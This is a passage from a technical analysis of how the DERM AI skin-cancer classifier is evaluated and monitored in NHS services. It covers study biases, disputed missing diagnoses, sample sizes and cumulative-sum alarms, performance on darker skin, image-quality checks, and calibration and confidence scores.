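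The new version missed more of the precancers and atypical moles. At Birmingham, DERM referred 87.4% of all lesions that needed a specialist, down from 93.4%. The paper's abstract omits this drop. It reports the sensitivity for skin cancer, 96% to 100%, alongside the specificity from the last row of the table, which uses a different definition of a correct answer. Under the definition used for the cancer sensitivity, version B's specificity is lower, at 64.8% in Birmingham and 60.6% in West Suffolk.

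Consultants working with Skin Analytics did the second reads. Some of the paper's percentages don't match its counts, so the percentages below are calculated from the counts.

| | Marked for discharge by DERM | Overturned by the second reader | Cancers among those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, Birmingham | 1,393 of 5,209 (26.7%) | 502 (36.0%) | 11 (2.2%) |
| Version A, West Suffolk | 168 of 945 (17.8%) | 81 (48.2%) | 1 (1.2%) |
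| Version B, Birmingham | 1,486 of 3,603 (41.2%) | 588 (39.6%) | 0 |
| Version B, West Suffolk | 297 of 1,171 (25.4%) | 146 (49.2%) | 0 |

The last row's denominator in the paper is 1,410, which counts every patient referred, including 239 whom DERM never assessed. The paper's 1.2% cancer rate for overturned version A cases covers only West Suffolk. The rate across both hospitals was 2.1% (12 of 583).

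Second readers were cautious, sending 1,317 patients on to the hospital, where dermatologists discharged 476 of them. For version A, second readers found 12 cancers in 1,561 reads. Skin Analytics now charges £17 for a second read, according to NICE. At that price, each cancer found would cost about £2,200.

None of the 734 cases overturned with version B were cancers. At version A's rate, about 15 would have been, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Either version B was much safer, or some diagnoses were still pending.

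Thomas and colleagues concluded that the evidence was good enough to remove the second read. That conclusion has commercial value for Skin Analytics, whose staff helped write the paper and analyse the results. The company also holds the data, and outside researchers must apply to it for access.

### Verification bias

After the second read, the service discharged 2,027 patients because DERM and the second reader agreed that their lesions were benign. None had returned with a cancer by the time of the analysis, so the paper reports a sensitivity of 100% for the whole service. But very few of those patients would have had a biopsy, so the figure depends on patients with missed cancers coming back and on someone noticing when they do.

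Verification bias is the distortion that arises when a classifier's label affects whether anyone checks the diagnosis. An undiscovered miss appears in neither the count of misses nor the count of cancers.

In the earlier example of 1,000 lesions, the classifier flagged 57 of 60 cancers. If nobody checks the lesions it cleared, the hospital knows of only the 57 flagged cancers and calculates a sensitivity of 100%. If the true sensitivity falls to 80%, the hospital knows of 48 cancers, again all flagged, and still calculates 100%. If a second reader spots two of every three missed cancers, the calculated sensitivity is 96.6% before the fall and 85.7% after it, compared with true values of 95% and 80%. Finding only some of the missed cancers therefore reveals the decline but makes it look smaller than it is.

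Doctors can't ethically biopsy every harmless-looking mole, so for many lesions a dermatologist's opinion has to serve as the final diagnosis. But dermatologists miss some cancers. NHS England's white paper pooled earlier studies and found that they detected 86.8% of melanomas face to face and 92.2% from images. It also lists 106 lesions that DERM labelled melanoma but a hospital dermatologist judged benign from the images. All 106 patients eventually had a biopsy, and the white paper credits DERM with recognising additional melanomas. Without the biopsies, those melanomas would have counted as DERM's false alarms.

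The dermatologists could also see DERM's label when they diagnosed each lesion. Thomas and colleagues doubt that this swayed them, because doctors tend to be sceptical of AI. Second readers overturned 36% to 49% of DERM's discharges, so they clearly weren't deferring to it. Staff may defer more as they get used to the system, and NICE suggests tracking how often clinicians disagree with DERM. A falling rate could mean that DERM has improved or that clinicians have stopped questioning it, and only biopsies and returning patients can show which.

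An autonomous service can still send a random sample of the lesions it labels benign for a second read, as the white paper recommends. With a 10% sample, each missed melanoma found represents about ten among all the lesions labelled benign. DERM labelled 40 melanomas benign in the white paper's data, so a 10% sample would have contained about four of them, but it could easily have contained one or eight by chance. The estimated number of misses could therefore range from 10 to 80, and the estimated sensitivity from 98.8% to 90.9%. These estimates also assume that the second reader recognises every melanoma in the sample.

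### The dispute over missing diagnoses

In a published commentary, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), three dermatology researchers with no stated link to the company, challenged the two-hospital study. They pointed out that DERM had assessed only 75.3% of the 14,500 patients referred, and that the paper did not report why each of the others was left out. If staff had excluded ambiguous lesions, DERM's results would look too good.

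Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, supplied the missing breakdown of the 3,575 excluded cases, all of which went to a dermatologist. The most common reasons were lesions too large for the lens (786), open or ulcerated lesions (693), and hair, tattoos or scars (588). They argued that this is not selection bias, because DERM is not meant for such lesions. That is a fair answer for most of the cases. But 498 had network or image quality problems, and in another 153 staff could not capture a dermoscopic image. Those are failures of the service rather than limits on its intended use, and lesions that are hard to photograph may also be hard to classify.

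The commentary's most serious objection was about the number of confirmed cancers. At Birmingham, 15.9% of patients had a confirmed skin cancer in the version A period and 8.0% in the version B period. At West Suffolk, the share fell from 15.5% to 9.7%. New software cannot change how many referred patients have cancer, so Anderson and colleagues suspected that many biopsies from the later period were still outstanding. If the earlier rates had continued, the two hospitals would have found about 460 more cancers in the version B period.

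Thomas and colleagues largely accepted this. They denied having counted patients awaiting results as benign, but agreed that the later accuracy figures could have attrition bias, which occurs when cases with missing outcomes differ from the rest. They also accepted that more missed cancers might emerge. They thought a serious problem was unlikely because the results were good for version A, which had more complete diagnoses.

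The cases still without a confirmed diagnosis may well have included a disproportionate number of DERM's errors. A lesion labelled melanoma probably gets an urgent biopsy, while one whose benign label was overturned may wait longer.

More melanomas labelled benign appeared in NHS England's later figures, which start in the month version B was launched. The figures include 40 such melanomas, 23 of them at Birmingham, which supplied about a third of the lesions. Most of the 40 had not yet spread below the top layer of skin, but at least 11 were invasive types. The white paper reports that no cause was found, though Birmingham's role as a specialist referral centre may have contributed. It does not give the number of melanomas at each hospital, so readers cannot calculate Birmingham's sensitivity from it.

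The white paper also calculates a sensitivity of 95.8% for invasive melanoma alone. This looks too high, because the calculation removes early melanomas from the misses, which fall from 59 to 34, but keeps all 776 correctly labelled melanomas, as if none of them were early.

Anderson and colleagues also objected that the specificity figures leave out atypical moles, which are among the hardest lesions to tell from melanoma. At Birmingham, version B classified only 78 of 193 atypical moles as non-malignant. If DERM had labelled those 78 benign, adding all 193 to the harmless lesions would lower the specificity from 73.4% to about 70%, so this omission matters less than the missing diagnoses.

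### Two studies from 2026

HealthDay (2026) reported in October that 86% of the 8,391 patients in the autonomous pathway consented to autonomous decisions. The report calls missed cancers rare but gives no number. In NHS England's data, DERM labelled 40 melanomas benign among 29,778 cases. At the same rate, it would miss about 11 melanomas among 8,391 patients, which would also be rare.

The report does not give the length of follow-up either, so finding no harm so far is weak evidence. Between 26% and 29% of the pathway's patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care. The lower rate is good for patients with harmless moles, but it leaves more lesions without a confirmed diagnosis. La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand, partly funded the study.

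A study with a biopsy for every lesion avoids this problem. In April, HealthDay (2026) reported on one by Helen Marsden of Skin Analytics and colleagues, who tested a device called DERM+ on lesions that doctors had already chosen to biopsy. Of the 992 images that passed the device's suitability checks, 513 showed cancers. DERM+ identified 93.7% of the 126 melanomas, all 102 squamous cell carcinomas and 99.2% of basal cell carcinomas. It missed eight melanomas, and with so few in the sample, its true sensitivity for melanoma could plausibly be from 88% to 97%.

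The biopsies show whether DERM+ was right about these lesions, but the lesions are unlike those in an ordinary clinic. More than half were cancers, compared with 6% of urgent referrals, and every harmless one had looked suspicious to a doctor. This probably explains why DERM+ cleared only 24.4% of the harmless lesions. The study also can't measure how often the device misses cancers that look harmless to doctors, because doctors would not have chosen those for biopsy.

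### How many melanomas a hospital needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know if sensitivity for melanoma has fallen from 95% to 90%, which would double the number of misses. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The standard formula for the number of melanomas is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 150

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. Because misses come in whole numbers, the hospital cannot match both targets exactly. If it raises the alarm at 12 misses in 150, it has a 7% risk of a false alarm and an 83% chance of detecting the fall. At 13 misses, these become 4% and 75%.

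Birmingham had 58 confirmed melanomas in the roughly six months of version B, so it would need about 15 months to reach 150. West Suffolk had 18 and would need more than four years. If Birmingham tested after six months with the same 5% limit on false alarms, it would need seven misses to raise an alarm and would detect a fall to 90% only 36% of the time.

Pooling data from several hospitals is much faster. The services in NHS England's white paper together confirmed about 40 melanomas a month, enough to reach 150 in four months. But a pooled figure can hide a problem at one site, such as a faulty lens. The count also restarts with each new software version. The white paper includes 586 lesions assessed by version 4.0.1, and at the usual rate only about 15 of them would be melanomas.

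The white paper proposes a different test, based on negative predictive value. It recommends checking 660 lesions at a time and raising the alarm if the value for melanoma is clearly below 99%. That alarm would come late. In the paper's own data, DERM correctly ruled out melanoma in 26,885 lesions, so it would have to miss 272 of the 835 melanomas before the negative predictive value fell to 99%. Its sensitivity would by then be 67%.

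In the white paper's simulations, checks every three months took an average of 109 days to detect a fall to 98%. If the melanoma rate and specificity stayed the same, that would mean missing about two-thirds of melanomas. A fall to 97%, which took 48 days to detect, would mean missing nearly all of them. The white paper also simulated a fall to 96%, which could not happen under these conditions because there would not be enough melanomas to miss. A hospital that counts melanomas directly would notice a problem much sooner.

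### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart updates after each diagnosed melanoma and signals a problem as soon as misses start to cluster, whereas a fixed test produces no result until all 150 melanomas have been diagnosed.

The chart keeps a running score that can never fall below zero. Each melanoma changes the score according to how much more likely the classifier's result would be at 90% sensitivity than at 95%. A miss is twice as likely at 90%, so it adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693. A correct answer is slightly less likely, so it changes the score by ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. After dividing both values by 0.054 and rounding, a miss adds 13 points and a correct answer subtracts one.

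Suppose the team sets the alarm at 40 points. Birmingham's 58 correct answers in a row would leave the score at zero. The table continues from there with invented results and shows only the misses.

| Melanoma missed | Correct answers since the last miss | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64th | 63 | 0 | 13 |
| 73rd | 8 | 5 | 18 |
| 86th | 12 | 6 | 19 |
| 92nd | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| 101st | 8 | 19 | 32 |
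| 105th | 3 | 29 | 42 (alarm) |

No miss triggers the alarm on its own. Three misses in a row would bring the total to only 39, and 13 correct answers after a miss cancel its effect on the total.

With these settings, a classifier that stays at 95% sensitivity sets off a false alarm about once every 430 melanomas on average, or nearly four years at Birmingham's rate. If sensitivity falls to 90% while the score is at zero, the alarm comes after an average of 71 melanomas, or just over seven months. If it falls to 80%, the average is 23 melanomas, or less than two and a half months. A higher alarm level would give fewer false alarms but slower detection.

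These times assume that the hospital learns of misses as quickly as it learns of correct answers, but it usually learns of misses later. A flagged melanoma may have a biopsy result within weeks, while a missed one may stay unknown until the patient returns, perhaps more than a year later. The most recent part of the chart will therefore look better than it should. The team should enter each melanoma by the date of its photograph and recalculate the score whenever an old miss is discovered. In an autonomous service where no sample of images gets a second read, the score could stay near zero for a long time after sensitivity had fallen.

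### Patients with black or brown skin

The data from Thomas and colleagues included 94 lesions with a final diagnosis in patients with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI. Only one was an invasive cancer, a basal cell carcinoma, and DERM sent it to a dermatologist. Sensitivity was therefore 100%, but with only one cancer the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 100%. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 90%, DERM would have to catch 29 cancers without a miss. At one cancer in 94 lesions, that would take about 2,700 lesions, but these two hospitals recorded 94 in 15 months.

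Of the 94 lesions, 88 were harmless. DERM cleared 39 of these (44%) and flagged the other 49, which were false alarms. About two-thirds of the 94 went through version B, which cleared more than 70% of harmless lesions overall, so DERM should have cleared about 65% if skin type made no difference. The gap is too large to be chance alone. DERM may flag harmless lesions more often on dark skin, or these patients may have had different kinds of lesion.

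Staff did not have to record skin type, and it is missing for 3,808 of the 8,571 lesions. Some of those 3,808 are probably from patients with dark skin.

NHS England's white paper gives a negative predictive value of 100% for melanoma among 976 lesions on skin types V and VI, but it doesn't give the number of melanomas. If there were only two or three, a rule that cleared every lesion would have had a negative predictive value of at least 99.7%.

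According to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, this uncertainty is why these patients keep their second reads. Skin Analytics replies that no evidence shows DERM doing worse on black or brown skin, and that only 0.5% of UK skin cancers occur in Black and Asian patients. Even if both statements are true, the lack of evidence is weak reassurance because there are so few cases in which a difference could show up. If the same share applied to the 25,000 cancers the company says DERM has helped to find, about 125, across all types of skin cancer, would be in Black and Asian patients.

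NICE's plan requires the company to provide essential evidence by the end of the three years on DERM's accuracy in skin types V and VI, and on its effect on waiting times, appointments and costs. A comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists reading images was also essential until March 2026, when NICE reclassified it as useful but not essential. NICE originally preferred staff to measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records how much light the skin reflects. It now accepts the Fitzpatrick scale, which is quicker but relies on judgement.

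More data from the current service will still leave out the palms, soles and nails, which DERM does not assess and where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma.

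## Checking each image and the classifier's confidence

Confirmed diagnoses can take months to reveal that a classifier is failing, but the service has to decide immediately whether to accept the classifier's answer for each lesion or refer the case to a dermatologist. Before the classifier scores an image, staff and software can reject lesions and photographs that the classifier was not built to read. Afterwards, the service can refer cases in which the classifier's confidence is low. These checks catch many poor photographs and borderline lesions, but neither reliably catches a clear photograph of a disease that was missing from the training data.

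### Eligibility rules and approved equipment

The first check is a list of rules for staff. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026), the manual for DERM version 5.0, adds several rules to the exclusions described earlier. Staff must not submit a picture that contains a felt-tip mark, sticker or ruler. They must not put immersion fluid, a liquid that some dermatoscopes need, between the lens and the skin, because it can leave artefacts in the image. The manual also warns that DERM does not screen for rare cancers such as Merkel cell carcinoma. Staff can't use that warning to exclude lesions, because nobody knows that a lesion is a Merkel cell carcinoma until after the biopsy.

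DERM analyses only the image, so it doesn't use the patient's age or the recorded location of the lesion. The hospital's software may hold both facts, and could block an image of a 17-year-old's mole or of a lesion on the sole of the foot before DERM scores it. Otherwise, the person taking the image has to apply these rules.

A change of lens can alter the classifier's results even when the picture looks fine. In one of Skin Analytics' studies, DERM's sensitivity for skin cancer was 97.5% with one lens and 93.4% with another on the same model of phone, at almost the same specificity. At those rates, DERM would miss 25 of 1,000 cancers with the first lens and 66 with the second. Results also differed between phones in another study, where DERM's AUROC for squamous cell carcinoma was 0.885 with an iPhone 11 and 0.849 with a Samsung phone. The company therefore permits only combinations of phone,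 lens and connecting clip that it has tested.

The unapproved dermatoscope at the two English hospital trusts shows how this rule can fail. An audit found the images taken with it only afterwards, and Thomas and colleagues left them in their results. A clip-on lens usually has no electronic connection to the phone, so the image file can record the phone's model but not the lens. A hospital could have staff record the lens's serial number at the start of each clinic, which would catch the wrong lens on the first day.

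### Checking the photograph

DERM runs two automatic checks before it looks for cancer. It first tests whether the picture shows skin and is the expected type, either dermoscopic or an ordinary close-up. It then rejects pictures that are too dark or too blurred. Version 5.0 can read close-ups alone or with a dermoscopic image, but at least two close-ups must pass. If the dermoscopic image fails, DERM stops, even if the close-ups pass.

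One common way to detect blur is to measure how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. A blurred picture has fewer abrupt changes at the edges of hairs and pigment than a sharp one. This method can wrongly reject a sharp picture of a smooth, pale lesion, so developers may instead train a small network on photographs that clinicians have marked as usable or unusable.

When an image fails the quality check, staff can take another, so it helps to run the check while the patient is still there. *DermAI Clinical Dermatology Acquisition Through Quality Driven Image Collection* (Bezerra, dos Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that does this on the device during the consultation. Skin Analytics warns that lesions on the ear or over bone are hard to focus on and that staff may never get an acceptable image of them. Patients go to a clinician in those cases.

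How many images fail depends on whether anyone can retake them. In the DERM+ study that HealthDay reported in April, 82 of 1,074 images (7.6%) failed the suitability checks. The study reanalysed stored images from an earlier trial, so nobody could retake them. In routine use in 2025, Skin Analytics counted 786 failures among 117,824 lesions (0.7%). This figure probably counts lesions that never produced an acceptable image and leaves out first attempts that staff corrected.

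The study's 93.7% sensitivity for melanoma also covers only the images that passed. If melanomas were as common among the 82 rejected images as among those that passed, about ten patients with melanoma got no result from DERM+. In a clinic, those patients would see a clinician, so a rejection adds an appointment but should not cause a missed cancer.

A classifier can classify a photograph incorrectly even if the photograph passes every image check. DERM's manual, for example, describes checks for image type, darkness and blur, but none for ink, an unapproved lens or an unfamiliar disease.

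### Reject classes for unfamiliar conditions

Softmax divides all the probability among the diagnoses on the list, even when none of them is correct. A reject class adds a "none of these" option, which the network learns from examples of conditions outside the list. Teams in the 2019 ISIC competition had to recognise unfamiliar conditions without such examples, and mostly failed.

In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google (2021) tested what a classifier gains from training on examples of unfamiliar conditions. They used 14,427 cases from 17 clinics in California and Hawaii, photographed with ordinary cameras. They treated the 26 most common skin conditions as familiar and the other 199 as unfamiliar. The network trained on 68 of the unfamiliar conditions and was tested on 65 different ones, so it would fail if it had only memorised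 the rare conditions in its training data.

The simplest design puts all 68 rare conditions in one reject class. But those conditions have little in common, so the researchers also tried giving each its own class. The score for "unfamiliar" is then the sum of the 68 probabilities. Training minimises

L = −ln p(condition) − λ ln p(group)

where the group is either "familiar" or "unfamiliar", and λ sets how much the group matters. Suppose the network sees a rare condition and gives it a probability of 0.10, with another 0.50 spread over the other rare conditions. The first term is −ln 0.10 = 2.30, a large penalty for choosing the wrong condition. The group probability is 0.60, so the second term is only 0.51λ. It rewards the network for at least recognising that the condition is rare, which is the part that should carry over to new diseases.

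| Method | AUROC for unfamiliar conditions | Accuracy on familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability, no reject class | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| One reject class | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 reject classes, λ = 0 | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| 68 reject classes, λ = 0.1 | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| Five varied networks with 68 reject classes | 0.830 | 76.3% |

When the group was weighted too heavily, at λ = 1, accuracy on familiar conditions fell to 50.5%. More examples raised AUROC from 0.731 with 17 rare conditions to 0.794 with 68, where it had not yet levelled off.

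Even the best system would have to refer 61.4% of familiar cases to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. On the test set, that means referring 890 of 937 unfamiliar cases and about 732 of 1,192 familiar ones, or three-quarters of all cases. A reject class can reduce the number of unfamiliar diseases that get a confident wrong label, but using it to catch nearly all of them would leave few cases to automate.

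### Softmax confidence and calibration

The usual confidence score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest probability that the classifier gives to any diagnosis. A service chooses a threshold, such as 0.9, accepts answers at or above it and refers the rest. MSP requires no extra computation, but it doesn't reflect how high the raw scores were or anything unusual in the network's features, so the scar in the earlier example got the same 97.6% as a typical basal cell carcinoma.

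DERM labels some lesions "probable basal cell carcinoma" and others "possible melanoma". Skin Analytics chooses the word for each diagnosis, using "probable" if more than 30% of lesions with that label turn out to have the disease and "possible" if fewer do. Every lesion labelled melanoma gets "possible", whether its score is barely over the threshold or far above it, so the word can't be used as a confidence score for an individual lesion, though it can look like one.

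Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a calibrated classifier gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, about 90 of them are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose a classifier's answers fall into two bins. The first has 600 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 90% of them are right. The second has 400 answers with an average confidence of 70%, and 60% of them are right. The classifier's calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

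Temperature scaling is the standard correction for overconfidence. It divides every raw score by one number, T, before applying softmax. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of images with known diagnoses. With T = 2, the classifier's confidence on the basal cell carcinoma with raw scores of 9, 5 and 4 drops from 97.6% to 82.1%. Its confidence on the scar, with raw scores of 1, −3 and −4, also drops to 82.1%, so confidence still doesn't distinguish the two images.

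Calibration and the ability to find errors are different properties. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, simulated 10,000 answers from two classifiers that always gave the same labels as each other. The first classifier's confidence matched its true chance of being right, anywhere from 0 to 1. The second's confidence was the same values compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1. Their calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but both separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82. A threshold of 0.5 on the first accepts the same cases as a threshold of 0.95 on the second.

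Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling does not affect error detection, because it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. The ranking never changes with two diagnoses, but it can with three or more. For example, if one image has raw scores of 5, 4 and −4 and another has 5, 3.2 and 3.2, their maximum softmax probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 73% and 75%, so the first looks less certain. At a temperature of 2 they are 62% and 55%, so the second looks less certain.

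Temperature scaling can also change the decisions of a device that has a separate cancer threshold. In the basal cell carcinoma example, the second raw score belongs to melanoma, whose probability rises from 1.8% to 11.1% when T goes from 1 to 2. With a melanoma threshold of 5%, the device would report melanoma only after scaling. Anyone who recalibrates such a device has to reset its thresholds.

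### Ensembles, dropout sampling and repeated images

Another way to estimate confidence is to get several answers and see if they agree. In an ensemble, developers train several networks separately, usually from different random starting points, and average their probabilities. If three networks give a lesion melanoma scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, the average is 0.11, which is above a threshold of 0.05, although the first two scores are below it. Ensembles are often more accurate than single networks too, but they take more computing to train and run. They also fail when all the networks make the same mistake, as happened with some lesions in the MIDAS study.

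Dropout sampling produces several predictions for the same image from a single network. During training, many networks use dropout, which switches off a random share of their internal units on each pass so that no unit becomes indispensable. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on and run the same image 20 times, they get 20 slightly different sets of probabilities. They can average these and compute the entropy of the average, −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability and highest when every diagnosis is equally likely.

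A third option is to rotate the image in 90-degree steps and mirror each version, giving eight copies of the same lesion. If some copies score above the cancer threshold and others below it, the service refers the case. This identifies some unstable cases, but repeat photographs reveal more.

The rule for combining the classifier's answers matters as much as the number of photographs. Suppose a classifier misses a cancer in 10% of photographs and wrongly flags a harmless lesion in 30%, and its errors on three photographs of the same lesion are independent. A majority vote would miss 2.8% of cancers and flag 21.6% of harmless lesions. Referring a lesion if any photograph looks suspicious would miss 0.1% of cancers but flag 65.7% of harmless lesions. In practice, a melanoma that looks like a mole will look like one in every photograph, so the errors are not independent and both rules would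 miss more cancers than these figures suggest.

A DERM+ study described by Skin Analytics used the most frequent result across several dermoscopic images of each lesion. DERM+ flagged all 54 melanomas, squamous cell carcinomas and basal cell carcinomas, but cleared only 18% of the harmless lesions, which were all due for biopsy.

### Risk-coverage curves

With a higher confidence threshold, the service accepts fewer wrong answers but refers more cases. Coverage is the share of cases in which the service accepts the classifier's answer, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. To draw a risk-coverage curve, a team sorts its cases from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time, and plots the risk at each level of coverage. If the confidence score is good, risk stays low until coverage is high.

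Suppose a clinic accepts the classifier's answers when their MSP is at least 0.9. It accepts answers for 700 of 1,000 lesions, and 14 of them are wrong. After changing its camera, the clinic accepts answers for 750 of the next 1,000 lesions, and 60 of them are wrong. The table shows these invented results alongside other possible thresholds.

| Lowest MSP accepted | Accepted before | Errors before | Accepted after | Errors after |
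|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 500 | 5 (1%) | 550 | 33 (6%) |
| 0.90 | 700 | 14 (2%) | 750 | 60 (8%) |
| 0.70 | 850 | 34 (4%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Accept all | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 1,000 | 130 (13%) |

At a threshold of 0.9, switching to the new camera raises coverage from 70% to 75%, but it also raises the error rate among accepted cases from 2% to 8%. A manager who tracked only the number of referrals would think the new camera was an improvement. Raising the threshold to 0.97 would still leave an error rate of 6%, three times the original rate.

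The classifier's confidence can rise along with its error rate if the new camera makes lesions look more like harmless ones in the training data. For example, a brighter image can make a melanoma look paler and smoother, and the network may classify it as a mole with higher confidence.

The team can detect this change with a fairly small sample of accepted cases, as long as it gets reliable diagnoses for them. In a random sample of 100, it would expect two errors before the change and eight after it. If it raised the alarm at six or more errors, it would get a false alarm less than 2% of the time and detect the change 82% of the time. Missed cancers are much rarer than errors overall, so detecting an increase in them would take a far larger sample.

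### What comparisons of confidence scores have found

More elaborate scores have seldom beaten MSP by much. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina, but no skin images. None consistently beat MSP. The test images were similar to the training data, so the comparison covered ordinary errors but not those caused by a change of camera or disease.

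*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly found that, on non-medical images, a simple softmax score performed best overall across different sources of error. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) applied the same approach to four medical tasks, including telling benign from malignant lesions in dermoscopic images. They created three kinds of shift by blurring, brightening or distorting the images, by holding back all the images from one clinic, and by holding back certain types of lesion.

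They measured each score by the area under its risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate as the service accepts fewer and fewer cases. A lower area is better. These are some of their results for dermoscopy.

| Confidence score | No shift | Altered images | New clinic | Unfamiliar lesion types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.54% | 0.91% | 0.80% | 49.3% |
| MSP averaged over dropout samples | 0.54% | 0.91% | 0.80% | 49.3% |
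| ConfidNet, an added network that predicts the probability of the true diagnosis | 0.58% | 0.98% | 0.81% | 51.1% |
| DeVries and Taylor's method, which trains the network to estimate its own confidence | 0.80% | 1.08% | 0.88% | 45.5% |

For the last column, the network was trained without keratosis-like lesions, which are benign, or actinic keratoses, which the researchers counted as malignant. It then classified these lesions as benign or malignant and got about half wrong, even when the error rate was averaged over increasingly strict confidence thresholds. None of the nine confidence scores brought this average below 45%. Some of these errors would be false alarms, because the unfamiliar benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes like the malignant lesions in the training data.

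The low figures in the other columns also need careful interpretation, because this measure counts all errors equally. In a collection of mostly harmless lesions, it can stay below 1% while the classifier misses a large share of the cancers.

Dropout sampling did not change the results on the dermoscopic images to three significant figures, which suggests that it hardly changed how the network ranked them. On lung scans, it reduced the average error rate from 6.69% to 5.80%. The best score could also vary between clinics. DeVries and Taylor's method beat all the others on images from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York but did poorly on those from Barcelona. A hospital therefore has to test scores on its own images rather than choose one from published averages.

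Researchers disagree about how to evaluate confidence scores. Bernhardt and colleagues object that a more accurate classifier gets a better risk-coverage curve even if its confidence score is no better at finding errors. They prefer the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. Bungert and colleagues want a measure that covers the classifier and its confidence score together, because a silent failure happens only when both fail. A hospital choosing between products should care about the combined result, because the remaining errors affect its patients. A developer trying to improve the confidence score needs the AUROC as well.

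A newer system combines several of these methods. Islam and Ferdouse (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification*, averaged 20 dropout samples from each of three networks. They accepted an answer only if its highest probability was at least 0.7 and its entropy was below 1.0. They tested the system on a fifth of HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images with seven diagnoses. The system's answers were accepted for 1,508 images, or about 75%, and 96% of those answers were right.

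Those accepted answers included ten melanomas that the system labelled as moles. HAM10000 has 1,113 melanomas, so the fifth of the dataset used for testing would have contained about 223. The system referred about a third of them, but it accepted a mole label for roughly one in 22. If a service discharged patients with accepted mole labels, these ten melanomas would be silent failures.

The entropy rule added little because, with seven diagnoses, an answer whose highest probability is above about 0.75 always has an entropy below 1.0. The rule could therefore only affect answers between 0.70 and 0.75. Islam and Ferdouse report results only for accepted images and do not compare them with the MSP of a single network, so it is unclear how much the 60 passes per image helped. HAM10000 also contains several photographs of some lesions. Islam and Ferdouse do not mention keeping photographs of the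 same lesion in the same split, so some test images may show lesions that the networks had already seen in training. The system still needs testing on images from another clinic.

### Confidence for a device with cancer thresholds

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the wrong score for a device like DERM. It measures confidence in the most likely diagnosis, but DERM reports the most dangerous diagnosis that crosses its threshold. Bernhardt and colleagues note that, with two classes, MSP matches the classifier's confidence in its answer only if the decision threshold is 0.5.

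The three invented lesions below show the problem. The device's melanoma threshold is 0.05, and the clinic refers any case with an MSP below 0.9.

| | Mole | Seborrhoeic keratosis | Melanoma | MSP | Melanoma score ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion A | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Lesion B | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Lesion C | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 2.4 |

The device flags lesion C as melanoma, although its MSP of 0.80 is for seborrhoeic keratosis. It clears A and B. The MSP rule then sends B to a dermatologist because the network splits its probability between two harmless diagnoses, but accepts A, whose melanoma score is four times B's and just below the threshold for flagging.

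A better score measures how close a cleared lesion came to being flagged. For each condition k that needs a specialist, the device divides the probability p_k by its threshold t_k and takes the largest result:

m = max_k (p_k / t_k)

It clears a lesion only if m is below 1. The service can then arrange second reads for cleared lesions with the highest values of m, such as those above 0.5. This rule would refer A and accept B.

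In the earlier example of 1,000 lesions, the classifier cleared 661, including three cancers. Suppose a dermatologist reads the 100 cleared lesions with the highest m and recognises two of those cancers. Those 100 extra reads raise sensitivity from 95% to 98.3%. The team's curve for this score should show the share of all cancers missed at each level of coverage, because the error rate among cleared lesions (one minus the negative predictive value) barely changes when cancer is rare.

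A team can also choose the cut-off by cost, which requires calibrated probabilities. At the two English trusts, second reads at today's price of £17 would have cost about £2,200 for each cancer found. A hospital willing to pay that much for the next cancer should give a second read to every cleared lesion with at least a 0.8% chance of being cancer (£17 ÷ £2,200). This works only if about eight in 1,000 lesions with a predicted risk of 0.8% are cancers. If the hospital instead reads the 100 most suspicious lesions, only the ranking matters. The ranking is also imperfect, because the same value of m can mean a different risk for melanoma than for basal cell carcinoma.

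The hospital needs the scores to do any of this. DERM shows users a label and, optionally, a recommendation. Skin Analytics says the software also returns technical outputs that users don't see, so the hospital should ask before launch whether these include the score for each diagnosis. Even with the scores, a melanoma that scores 0.001 will stay near the bottom of the ranking.

### Conformal prediction sets

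Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a set of possible ones and guarantees how often the set will contain the true diagnosis. Thomas and colleagues mention it as a possible future output for DERM.

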